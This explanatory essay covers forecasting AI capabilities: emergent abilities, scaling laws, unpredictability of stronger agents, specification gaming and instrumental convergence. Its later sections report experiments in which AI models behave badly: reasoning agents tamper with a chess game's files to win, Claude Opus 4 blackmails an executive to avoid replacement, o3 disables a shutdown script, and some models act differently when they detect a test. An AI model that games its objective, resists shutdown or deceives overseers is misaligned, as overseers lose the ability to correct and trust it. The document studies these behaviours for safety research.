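Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such jumps. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their definition differs from Bedau's weak emergence.

A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without that change, using about eight times as much compute. Somebody who saw only that smaller models' scores stayed flat as compute increased could easily have concluded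 that more compute would never help.

Techniques can also appear useless in small models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering, beat ordinary prompting only at about 10²³ training operations. A developer who had tried it only on small models would have had good reason to abandon it.

Wei and his co-authors warned that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Three-digit addition appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. Chinchilla did well on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and a similar amount of compute. Better data can also allow an ability to appear in a smaller model. The size at which an ability appears in one family of models is therefore a poor predictor of when it will appear in another.

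### Ten correct steps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

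| Accuracy on each step | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Improving accuracy on each step from 50% to 80% raises the score by only 11 points, while improving it further to 95% adds another 49. A short test makes the change look even more sudden. At 50% accuracy per step, a model will usually score zero on 100 questions, the same as a model with no ability.

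Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems. When they counted the wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. They then made image-recognition networks seem to acquire an ability suddenly by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

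Their explanation accounts for part of the jump in GPT-3's addition. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, so scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to under 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. That is still a large improvement, but it looks much less sudden. The calculation is rough because some sums have four digits and a model's errors on different digits aren't independent.

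The two sides agree about more of the evidence than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and his co-authors had already found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved even while the score stayed near chance. They also argued that lack of partial credit can't be the whole explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and his co-authors replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. When they gave LaMDA credit for the probability it put on the right option, its jumps disappeared.

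Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that Wei also defended the strict scores, since in arithmetic only the right answer matters. This is a reasonable point about usefulness, because someone who needs a correct total gets little benefit from one with most of the digits right. A model's usefulness may therefore jump even if its underlying accuracy doesn't.

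### Are some jumps real?

Schaeffer and his co-authors didn't claim that language models can never have emergent abilities, and later work suggests that better scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, began to improve only once a model's loss fell below a certain level, even on measures that give partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output changed abruptly at the same time.

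The statistical test for a jump is also questionable. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call the last step a jump, but the measure that Schaeffer and his co-authors used gives this series a value of 8.5, below their threshold for emergence.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) provides a different kind of counterexample, a retrieval task that a network can't solve unless it has a minimum number of layers, however researchers score the answers. Anyone who knew that minimum could predict which networks would fail, so a jump can be both real and predictable. As recently as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

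### A smooth curve is not yet a forecast

Smooth improvement doesn't make an ability predictable either. Schaeffer and his co-authors found their smooth curves after other people had trained the large models and reported the jumps. To forecast the results, they would have needed to choose the right measure, know how many steps an answer takes, and extrapolate the accuracy per step. Small errors in accuracy per step lead to large errors in the forecast. If a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per step, give or take two points, her forecast for a ten-step answer runs from 48% to 74%. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in the sense that their paper doesn't explain when a score will suddenly improve.

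The smooth curves show that researchers who had recorded partial credit for the small models would have known the models were getting better at addition, even while the strict score stayed near zero. The improvement was predictable in kind, but predicting its timing would have required a more careful fit.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by extrapolating the average logarithm of the success rate from models trained with up to a thousand times less compute (described in Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). The average followed a smooth trend, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems. Xu and colleagues note that OpenAI's method covered only part of the test.

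### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer later found, with Schoelkopf and other colleagues, that partial credit isn't enough to make multiple-choice scores predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), they followed each step from a model's probabilities to its score, for five families of models on twelve tests.

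One measure of a model's performance is the probability it gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of this probability rose closely with compute for about 90% of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). When the correct answer was compared only with the other options on the test, that share fell to 40%. Counting only whether the model ranked the correct option first weakened the correlation with compute further.

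Forecasting a multiple-choice score is difficult because it requires forecasting the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong option 0.5%, while a larger model gives them 2% and 3%. The larger model has doubled the probability of the right option, as a scaling law might have predicted, but it now chooses the wrong one. The Brier score, the partial-credit measure that had removed LaMDA's jumps, doesn't solve this problem, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

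### Forecasting test scores from smaller models

Since 2025, several groups have forecast test scores with errors of only a few percentage points. They base these forecasts on results from smaller models, mostly ones trained in the same way as the larger one, rather than on surveys of human forecasters like those described earlier.

Krajewski and his co-authors, a group at Apple, relate the fraction of correct answers $Q$ directly to compute:

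$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

If each tenfold increase in compute halves $-\ln Q$, a model that starts at 0.2% correct will go to 4%, 20%, 45% and then 67% over four such increases. The argument about multi-step answers gives much the same formula. If a correct answer needs a fixed number of independent tokens, then $-\ln Q$ is that number times the loss per token, so it falls as a power of compute towards zero if the loss does.

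They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller ones, and forecast the scores of models that used up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve tests was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

These are good forecasts, but they don't cover the hardest part of the problem, which is predicting when an ability will first appear. Krajewski and his co-authors fitted the formula only to results at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, so a developer can use it only to forecast how an ability will improve once it has appeared. A 6.7-fold extrapolation is also fairly short compared with the roughly 13-fold increase in compute over which GPT-3 rose from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition.

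Xu and colleagues at ByteDance tried to include questions that small models can't answer. They had eight small models answer each question 100 times, and grouped questions whose success rates rose in a similar way. The grouping matters because when questions differ greatly, their average loss can give the wrong average success rate. If a model has a loss of 0.1 on one answer and 3.0 on another, it will get the first right 90% of the time and the second 5%, an average of 48%. A calculation from the average loss of 1.55 would give only 21%.

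They extrapolated the groups that showed a clear trend, then used the result to estimate the score on the whole test. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error on eight tests was 1.55 points and the largest was 2.68. Four rival methods had average errors of 3.1 to 5.3 points, and the worst single error was 13. The forecast was less accurate for a model of a different design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, with an average error of 3.1 points and a largest error of 8.1.

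The last step of the method, which goes from the predictable questions to the whole test, relies on results from existing models, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2. That works well for a developer who is catching up. But a surprise would matter most when a developer is training the world's most capable model, and that developer has no model of similar ability to calibrate against.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of many earlier models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families outside its training data. But it predicts a model's later accuracy from the accuracy reached so far, so it is better suited to forecasting the rest of a training run than to forecasting a model before training begins.

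*Signal and Noise* (2025) measures prediction error as a percentage of the true score, so a two-point error counts as 2.5% when the true score is 80% and 20% when it is 10%. On one programming test, the Apple group's error was 1.5 points, or 13% of the true score.

### How often does this work?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report much less optimistic results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, where they re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed too much noise or no trend.

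Results on the same task can also differ between studies. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, and the two studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. Changing the text on which researchers measure the loss sometimes reversed which training data seemed better.

The disagreement with the Apple group is partly about which tests to count. Krajewski and his co-authors chose twelve popular tests and kept their training method nearly constant, while Lourie and his co-authors looked at a larger and more varied set. Some of the failures may also be easy to fix. One test showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in a set with a wider range of losses. Lourie and his co-authors say better methods may overcome many of the problems. Until then, a developer has to check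 that a test scales predictably before relying on a forecast for it.

This also limits who can make the forecasts. A developer can train a series of small models and keep the detailed results, but outsiders often have only the published scores. In 2023 Schaeffer and his co-authors couldn't examine PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla directly because the models were private. A new model's score may therefore be predictable in practice only for the company that trains it.

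### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to the report, how and why models acquire new capabilities is often difficult to predict, "even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*). This is close to the position Ganguli et al. took four years earlier.

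This is compatible with forecasting a test score to within two points. The successful forecasts concern tests that already exist. The International AI Safety Report warns of an "evaluation gap" between benchmark results and a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report also finds that tests before release don't always predict how a system will behave after release, and that progress up to 2030 could slow, level off or speed up.

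Some recent progress also comes from letting models use more computing power while they answer, which a law fitted only to training compute doesn't cover. The Apple group forecasts a simple case of this, how often at least one of several attempts at a programming problem will succeed.

### Steinhardt's two principles

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed two principles that can help anticipate abilities no test measures. The first is that an ability that would lower a model's training loss will probably appear eventually, even if current models show little of it. The second is that as models get larger and are trained on more and better data, complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones.

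Arithmetic fits the first principle, because some training text contains sums, and a model that can add will predict that text better. Chain-of-thought reasoning fits the second. Small models do best by answering at once, since they make mistakes when they reason at length, while larger models can reason reliably enough to benefit. These examples explain abilities that people had already observed, so they are weak evidence that the principles work as forecasts. Steinhardt also accepted that a useful ability might never appear, because the loss could stop falling or other abilities could be enough to lower it.

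He used the principles to forecast two worrying kinds of behaviour, deception and optimisation. He defined deception as misleading a human supervisor because it earns at least as much reward as doing the task properly, whatever the system's intentions. He defined optimisation as choosing from a wide range of actions according to their long-term consequences. He thought it more than 50% likely that both would lead future models to hack their rewards, meaning they would score well in ways their designers didn't want.

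Steinhardt explained with an example why blatant deception might appear suddenly. Suppose a supervisor gives a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, a deceptive answer 6.5 if she doesn't notice, and 1 if she does. If the chance of escaping notice is $q$, deception pays only when

$$6.5q+(1-q)>6,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q>\frac{10}{11}\approx 91\%.$$

A system that maximised its expected reward would never deceive her at 90% and always would at 92%. As with the ten-step answers, gradual improvement in an underlying skill abruptly changes what people observe. Steinhardt added that the change would be smoother in reality, because some deceptions are easier to get away with than others.

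Some evidence now supports part of the deception forecast. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release, says that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A system would need a similar skill to deceive only when nobody is likely to notice. But acting differently in a test isn't always deception in Steinhardt's sense, which also requires that misleading the supervisor earns at least as much reward as doing the task. The finding also doesn't show that the behaviour appeared suddenly.

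The optimisation forecast is harder to check. Steinhardt could already cite experiments from 2022 in which systems exploited flaws in their rewards more as they became larger or trained for longer. Further examples of reward hacking would fit his forecast but wouldn't confirm it, because a system can find a flaw by trial and error without planning ahead. To attribute the hacking to optimisation, researchers would have to show that systems which consider longer-term consequences do it more than otherwise similar systems.

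Steinhardt gave no date for either forecast and didn't say how common the behaviour would be, so neither could clearly fail. The forecasts gave developers a reason to look for deception and planning before either became a serious problem, but developers couldn't use them to work out which model would first deceive or plan, or in what situation.

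## Can anyone predict what a more capable agent will do?

Steinhardt's forecasts concerned systems that might plan better than the people supervising them. People can still predict some things about an agent that is better than they are at a task, as chess players often do. A club player can't say which moves a world champion will make against her, but she can be almost certain that she will lose.

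Chess federations put numbers on this with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is $d$ points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%, and a gap of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%. Longer contests are more predictable still. With a 400-point gap and no draws, the stronger player wins at least three games out of five about 99.3% of the time.

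Ratings come entirely from past results, so the forecaster can use them to predict the winner without knowing the rules of chess. Predicting the moves is far harder. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a forecaster who considers them all equally likely has a surprisal of 4.9 bits per move, or nearly 200 bits over 40 moves. If the 91% favourite wins, the surprisal of that result is only 0.14 bits.

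### Predicting the destination but not the route

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, built a general argument on this in two blog posts from October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. He asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays better than an ordinary grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief changes only his forecast of how the game will end. He expects it to end in one of the vast number of positions where Kasparov has won.

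His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, and he would predict the same if the friend lived in another part of the city. He has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the roads. He doesn't need to know the starting point, although he would need it to simulate the journey.

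Some readers of the post objected that none of this requires intelligence. One pointed out that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine, however unpredictable its bounces. Another compared the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the room will stay at about 20°C.

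The thermostat comparison helps to show when such forecasts work. A thermostat responds to whatever would push the temperature away from the target, and a driver who meets a closed road takes another one. The forecaster can ignore these disturbances as long as the system can correct for them. If the night is too cold for the heater, or every road to the airport is flooded, she has to consider the details again.

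### Is a surprising move a good sign?

Yudkowsky later developed the argument on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment and mathematics, under the name *Vingean uncertainty*. The more capable we believe an agent to be, the less sure we are of its actions and the surer we are of their outcome. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially increased intelligence.

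The Arbital page compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, a human observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about each program's next move. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, which will sooner or later pick a terrible move to which she had given a small probability.

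Strictly speaking, her beliefs are inconsistent. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so if she gives both programs the same probability for every move in every position, she should also give them the same chance of winning. An ideal Bayesian would notice this and change the probabilities of the moves. A real person can't multiply out all the possible games, and she bases her belief about the result on Deep Blue's record and the way it searches for winning positions, not on her beliefs about the moves.

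When Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, she should also usually conclude that it has found something she missed, and expect to lose sooner, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue should make her expect to win sooner. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* similarly noted that an opponent who moves completely at random is constantly surprising and almost always loses. Surprise alone is therefore no evidence of skill, and the observer needs some other reason to think her opponent is good.

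### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo turned away from a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a stone just beneath one of Lee's elsewhere. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Cade Metz's report in *Wired* that the commentators couldn't begin to judge whether the move was any good. Fan Hui, the European champion, said it was "not a human move".

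AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players from about 30 million moves in their recorded games, then improved by playing against itself. This let it estimate how likely a human was to make any given move. According to Google Arts & Culture, its estimate for move 37 was one in 10,000, which is a surprisal of 13.3 bits for somebody who expected AlphaGo to play like a human. The one-in-10,000 estimate doesn't describe how likely AlphaGo itself was to play the move, since it chose moves by searching ahead for the best chance of winning.

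AlphaGo won that game and the match, by four games to one. Most people had not predicted the win, so the match only partly illustrates Yudkowsky's argument that one can predict a win without predicting the moves that lead to it. Lee Sedol expected to win in a landslide. Hajin Lee, the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the two sides had equal chances. After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui the previous October, Scientific American quoted an expert who had expected Fan Hui to win and said the general feeling had been that computers would need another ten years or so to reach professional level.

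These forecasters knew AlphaGo's goal but lacked good evidence of its skill. The main public evidence was its games against Fan Hui, in which Go experts had found mistakes. Nobody outside DeepMind knew how much the program had improved in the five months since. An Elo calculation would not have helped much without enough games to rate AlphaGo reliably.

The same gap in knowledge made move 37 hard to interpret while the game was going on. Suppose a spectator is 80% sure that the program is working properly. She thinks that a working program would play such a strange move 2% of the time and a faulty one 10% of the time. After seeing the move, she should be only

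$$\frac{0.8\times 0.02}{0.8\times 0.02+0.2\times 0.1}\approx 44\%$$

sure that the program is working. A spectator who started at 99% would still be at 95%. Both are reasoning correctly from what they knew before the move. Nor does the win prove that move 37 decided the game. An Younggil, a professional player, admired Lee's reply and thought that the lead changed hands several times afterwards.

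Lee won the fourth game after a brilliant move of his own, move 78. Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning* reports that AlphaGo had also put the chance of a human playing this move at one in 10,000. AlphaGo then made several odd moves that turned out to be plain mistakes.

A single rating can also hide a weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. The adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversarial program. Elo's formula assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. This assumption works well among players who win in ordinary ways, but it can fail badly against an opponent that has looked for a particular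 flaw.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to prove that nobody can predict a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. He argues that a person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. Arbital gives a chess version of the argument, in which anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move.

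The argument is sound if being smart means making good decisions and the forecaster has to predict every decision unaided. But its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Yampolskiy claims that people can't predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that they may still do better than chance.

Predicting some of a more capable agent's decisions is much easier than predicting all of them. When a chess program is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict that move. She can also usually predict that the program will take a queen when it can do so safely. But even a forecaster with a 95% chance of predicting each move would predict all 40 moves of a game only about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). The few moves she missed might be the ones that won the game, so she could predict nearly every move and still be a far weaker player than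 the program.

Greater ability makes no difference in very simple games. Careful adults can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not find a better strategy. Greater ability can even make an agent easier to predict when one option is clearly best, because a weak player might choose any of the worse ones. This counts against a rule of thumb in Yampolskiy's paper, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between forecaster and agent.

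The proof also doesn't apply to a forecaster with a copy of the system. DeepMind's engineers could have given a second AlphaGo the position before move 37 and seen what it played, though a search spread over more than a thousand processors might not run identically twice. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this, saying that the designers of a superhuman chess program can no longer predict its exact moves without a machine's help. But to use a copy, the forecaster needs to know what situation the original will meet, and if the agent might do harm, the copy might too.

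Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible for ever. This follows only if a system can't be safe unless people can predict its specific actions, which is not always true. Nobody can guess which two primes a program will give as the factors of a 400-digit number, but anyone with a computer can multiply them and check. A designer can also limit a system so that it can take only acceptable actions. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Yampolskiy's pessimism is more plausible outside chess, where it is much harder to list everything an agent can do.

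His paper also reviews writers who think that much about a superintelligence would be predictable. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests starting with what the laws of physics rule out. For example, no amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes much further. He expects a superintelligence to be very good at making the world fit its values, so a forecaster who knew those values could predict roughly what the world would become. This applies the airport argument to the whole world, and it depends just as much on knowing the agent's goals.

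### When the forecaster has the wrong goal

Even in Go, people were slightly wrong about the goal. Human players often treat a big lead as a sign of good play, but AlphaGo tried to maximise its chance of winning by any margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Late in the second game, commentators thought its move 167 was a blunder that gave Lee a chance. An Younggil suggested that such slack-looking moves were better understood as a declaration of victory. Someone who thought AlphaGo was trying to build a big lead could still predict who would win, because the margin doesn't affect who wins. Outside games, a small error about an agent's goal can change the whole forecast.

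Behaviour that meets a stated objective without doing what the designers wanted is usually called specification gaming. Some of the best-documented cases come from simulated evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies the highest-scoring candidates with random changes. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and many co-authors collected first-hand accounts from researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020).

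In one account, Peter Krčah tried to evolve virtual creatures that could jump. He scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Many learned to jump, but some were tall towers that scored well without moving. Krčah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that a tower would gain nothing by standing still. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot high into the air without jumping.

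The forecast that evolution would produce creatures with high scores was correct both times. The mistake was to assume that a high score meant a good jump. That was true of the creatures Krčah had in mind, but evolution also produced very different ones. Predicting the towers required no new physics or long calculation. A colleague who asked for the easiest way to raise a centre of gravity might have thought of them in a minute, though the toppling pole would have been harder to guess.

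In another account, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates levelled off for a while, then rose again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. He made the inputs random, like those in the main environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He eventually succeeded by tracking reproduction in the main environment.

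The test in this experiment removed organisms that reproduced quickly while being tested, which left those that reproduced quickly only at other times. The organisms did not plan this or know that they were being tested. Anyone who selects systems by their behaviour in a test can expect some pressure towards systems that behave differently outside it, whether or not the systems are intelligent.

Language models can game an objective more directly. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told AI agents to win against a very strong chess program. The agents could type commands on the computer that ran the game. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, often tampered with the game instead of playing it, for example by overwriting the file that stored the position. GPT-4o and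 Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

A forecaster who looked only at playing strength would have given the agents almost no chance, and she would have been right if they had played by the rules. Elo's formula applies to games in which both players have to follow the rules. Yudkowsky's novice could rule out the chess program knocking over the board because it had no way to touch it, but these agents could tamper with theirs. "Win against this opponent" also poorly described what the researchers would have counted as a fair game. A forecaster who had the agent's instructions and its list of permitted commands could have predicted cheating in general terms.

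### Steps that many goals have in common

An agent's behavior may be partly predictable even when its goal is unknown. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to win at chess will both do better with more computing power, and neither will succeed if somebody switches it off first. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. His list includes staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

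Arbital illustrates this with an alien machine. An engineer who found superconducting cables inside could guess that they carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. She might be surer of the machine's methods than of its purpose. This reverses the airport example, because the forecaster predicts a stop at the petrol station without knowing the destination.

Alex Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and colleagues gave a version of the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose an agent can shut down now, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which lets it choose later among $n$ others. If its goal ranks all $n+1$ outcomes in a random order, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that it does better by continuing is

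$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With nine other outcomes, that is 90%. Their theorems compare goals instead of assuming a random one. In environments with a suitable symmetry, most ways of rearranging a goal's rewards among the outcomes make it best to keep more options open.

The 90% in this example depends on treating shutdown as a single outcome. If what people do after the shutdown matters to the agent's goal, and we count nine versions of that too, the figure falls to 50%. The 90% also depends on choosing the goal at random, whereas developers train systems towards particular kinds of behaviour. The theorems describe an agent that always makes the best choice for its goal, and Turner has since warned against reading them as forecasts of what trained systems will do.

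The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Even with randomly chosen desires, he found some bias towards keeping the same desires, towards choices that leave more options open later, and towards leaving less to chance. He found no bias towards the other items, and concluded that the argument at best weakly supports the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. By this standard, Yampolskiy's statement that all sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue the same intermediate goals goes too far, since an agent that only wants to finish one calculation and then stop, for example, has little use for wealth or a long life.

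That leaves the more modest forecast that an agent with a demanding, long-term goal will tend to seek resources and avoid being stopped unless something in its goals or training prevents this. Several experiments in 2025 tested whether current models behave that way. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) put 16 models in charge of email at invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. The models didn't do this in control runs, where there was no plan to replace the model and its goal didn't conflict with the company's.

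The contrast with the control runs matches the argument's prediction, but the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. In a separate analysis, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test. Models also learn from a lot of fiction about machines that refuse to be switched off, so a model might be following a familiar story instead of working out what its goal required.

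Palisade Research tried a simpler set-up in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). A model working through easy mathematics problems received a warning that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 disabled the script that would have shut the computer down. With an instruction to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected the model was confused about which instruction took priority. They reran the experiment with a clear statement that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared.

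Their result fits a model that was trying to complete its task better than one that valued its own survival. Omohundro's argument can still hold, because he never claimed that an agent had to value survival for its own sake. A model whose goal is to finish the problems has a reason to disable the script, unless obeying the shutdown instruction comes first. A forecaster therefore needs to know the exact priority of a model's instructions at least as much as its general ability. The evidence also no longer comes only from invented scenarios, since AI agents under test broke into the computers of outside organisations in 2026. But access to a computer can be useful for almost any task, so a break-in alone does not show which goal an agent was pursuing.

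## How can one tell afterwards whether a surprise was foreseeable?

After an event such as the AI break-ins of 2026, people ask whether anyone could have foreseen it. Hindsight bias makes their answers unreliable, because knowing what happened changes how likely it seems to have been. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the bias experimentally in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

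### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of real but obscure events. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group of students read only the account. Each of four other groups read the same account with a final sentence that stated a different outcome as fact, so three of these groups read something false. Every student then used the account to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

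Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57%, which reduces the surprisal of that outcome from 1.6 bits to 0.8. False outcomes had the same effect. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those who had read no outcome. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, and in all 24 comparisons the students gave a higher probability to the outcome they had read about, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

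Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentions that the British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who had read no outcome rated this fact 4.3 on average. Those who had read that the British won rated it 5.8, and those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.1.

An outcome can be a good reason to revise an estimate. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars like the one being judged, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win this one too, the judge can properly raise his estimate of their chances above 50%. But this doesn't explain Fischhoff's second experiment, in which he told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely on average than students who hadn't been told. In a third experiment,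 students had to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and the difference was 8.7 points.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

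### How strong is the bias?

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when it pooled all the comparisons. The other failure, a 2024 study that also looked at depressive symptoms, describes its result in almost the same words as *Hindsight Bias*, so the two may share data. If they do, the results are closer to one success and one failure.

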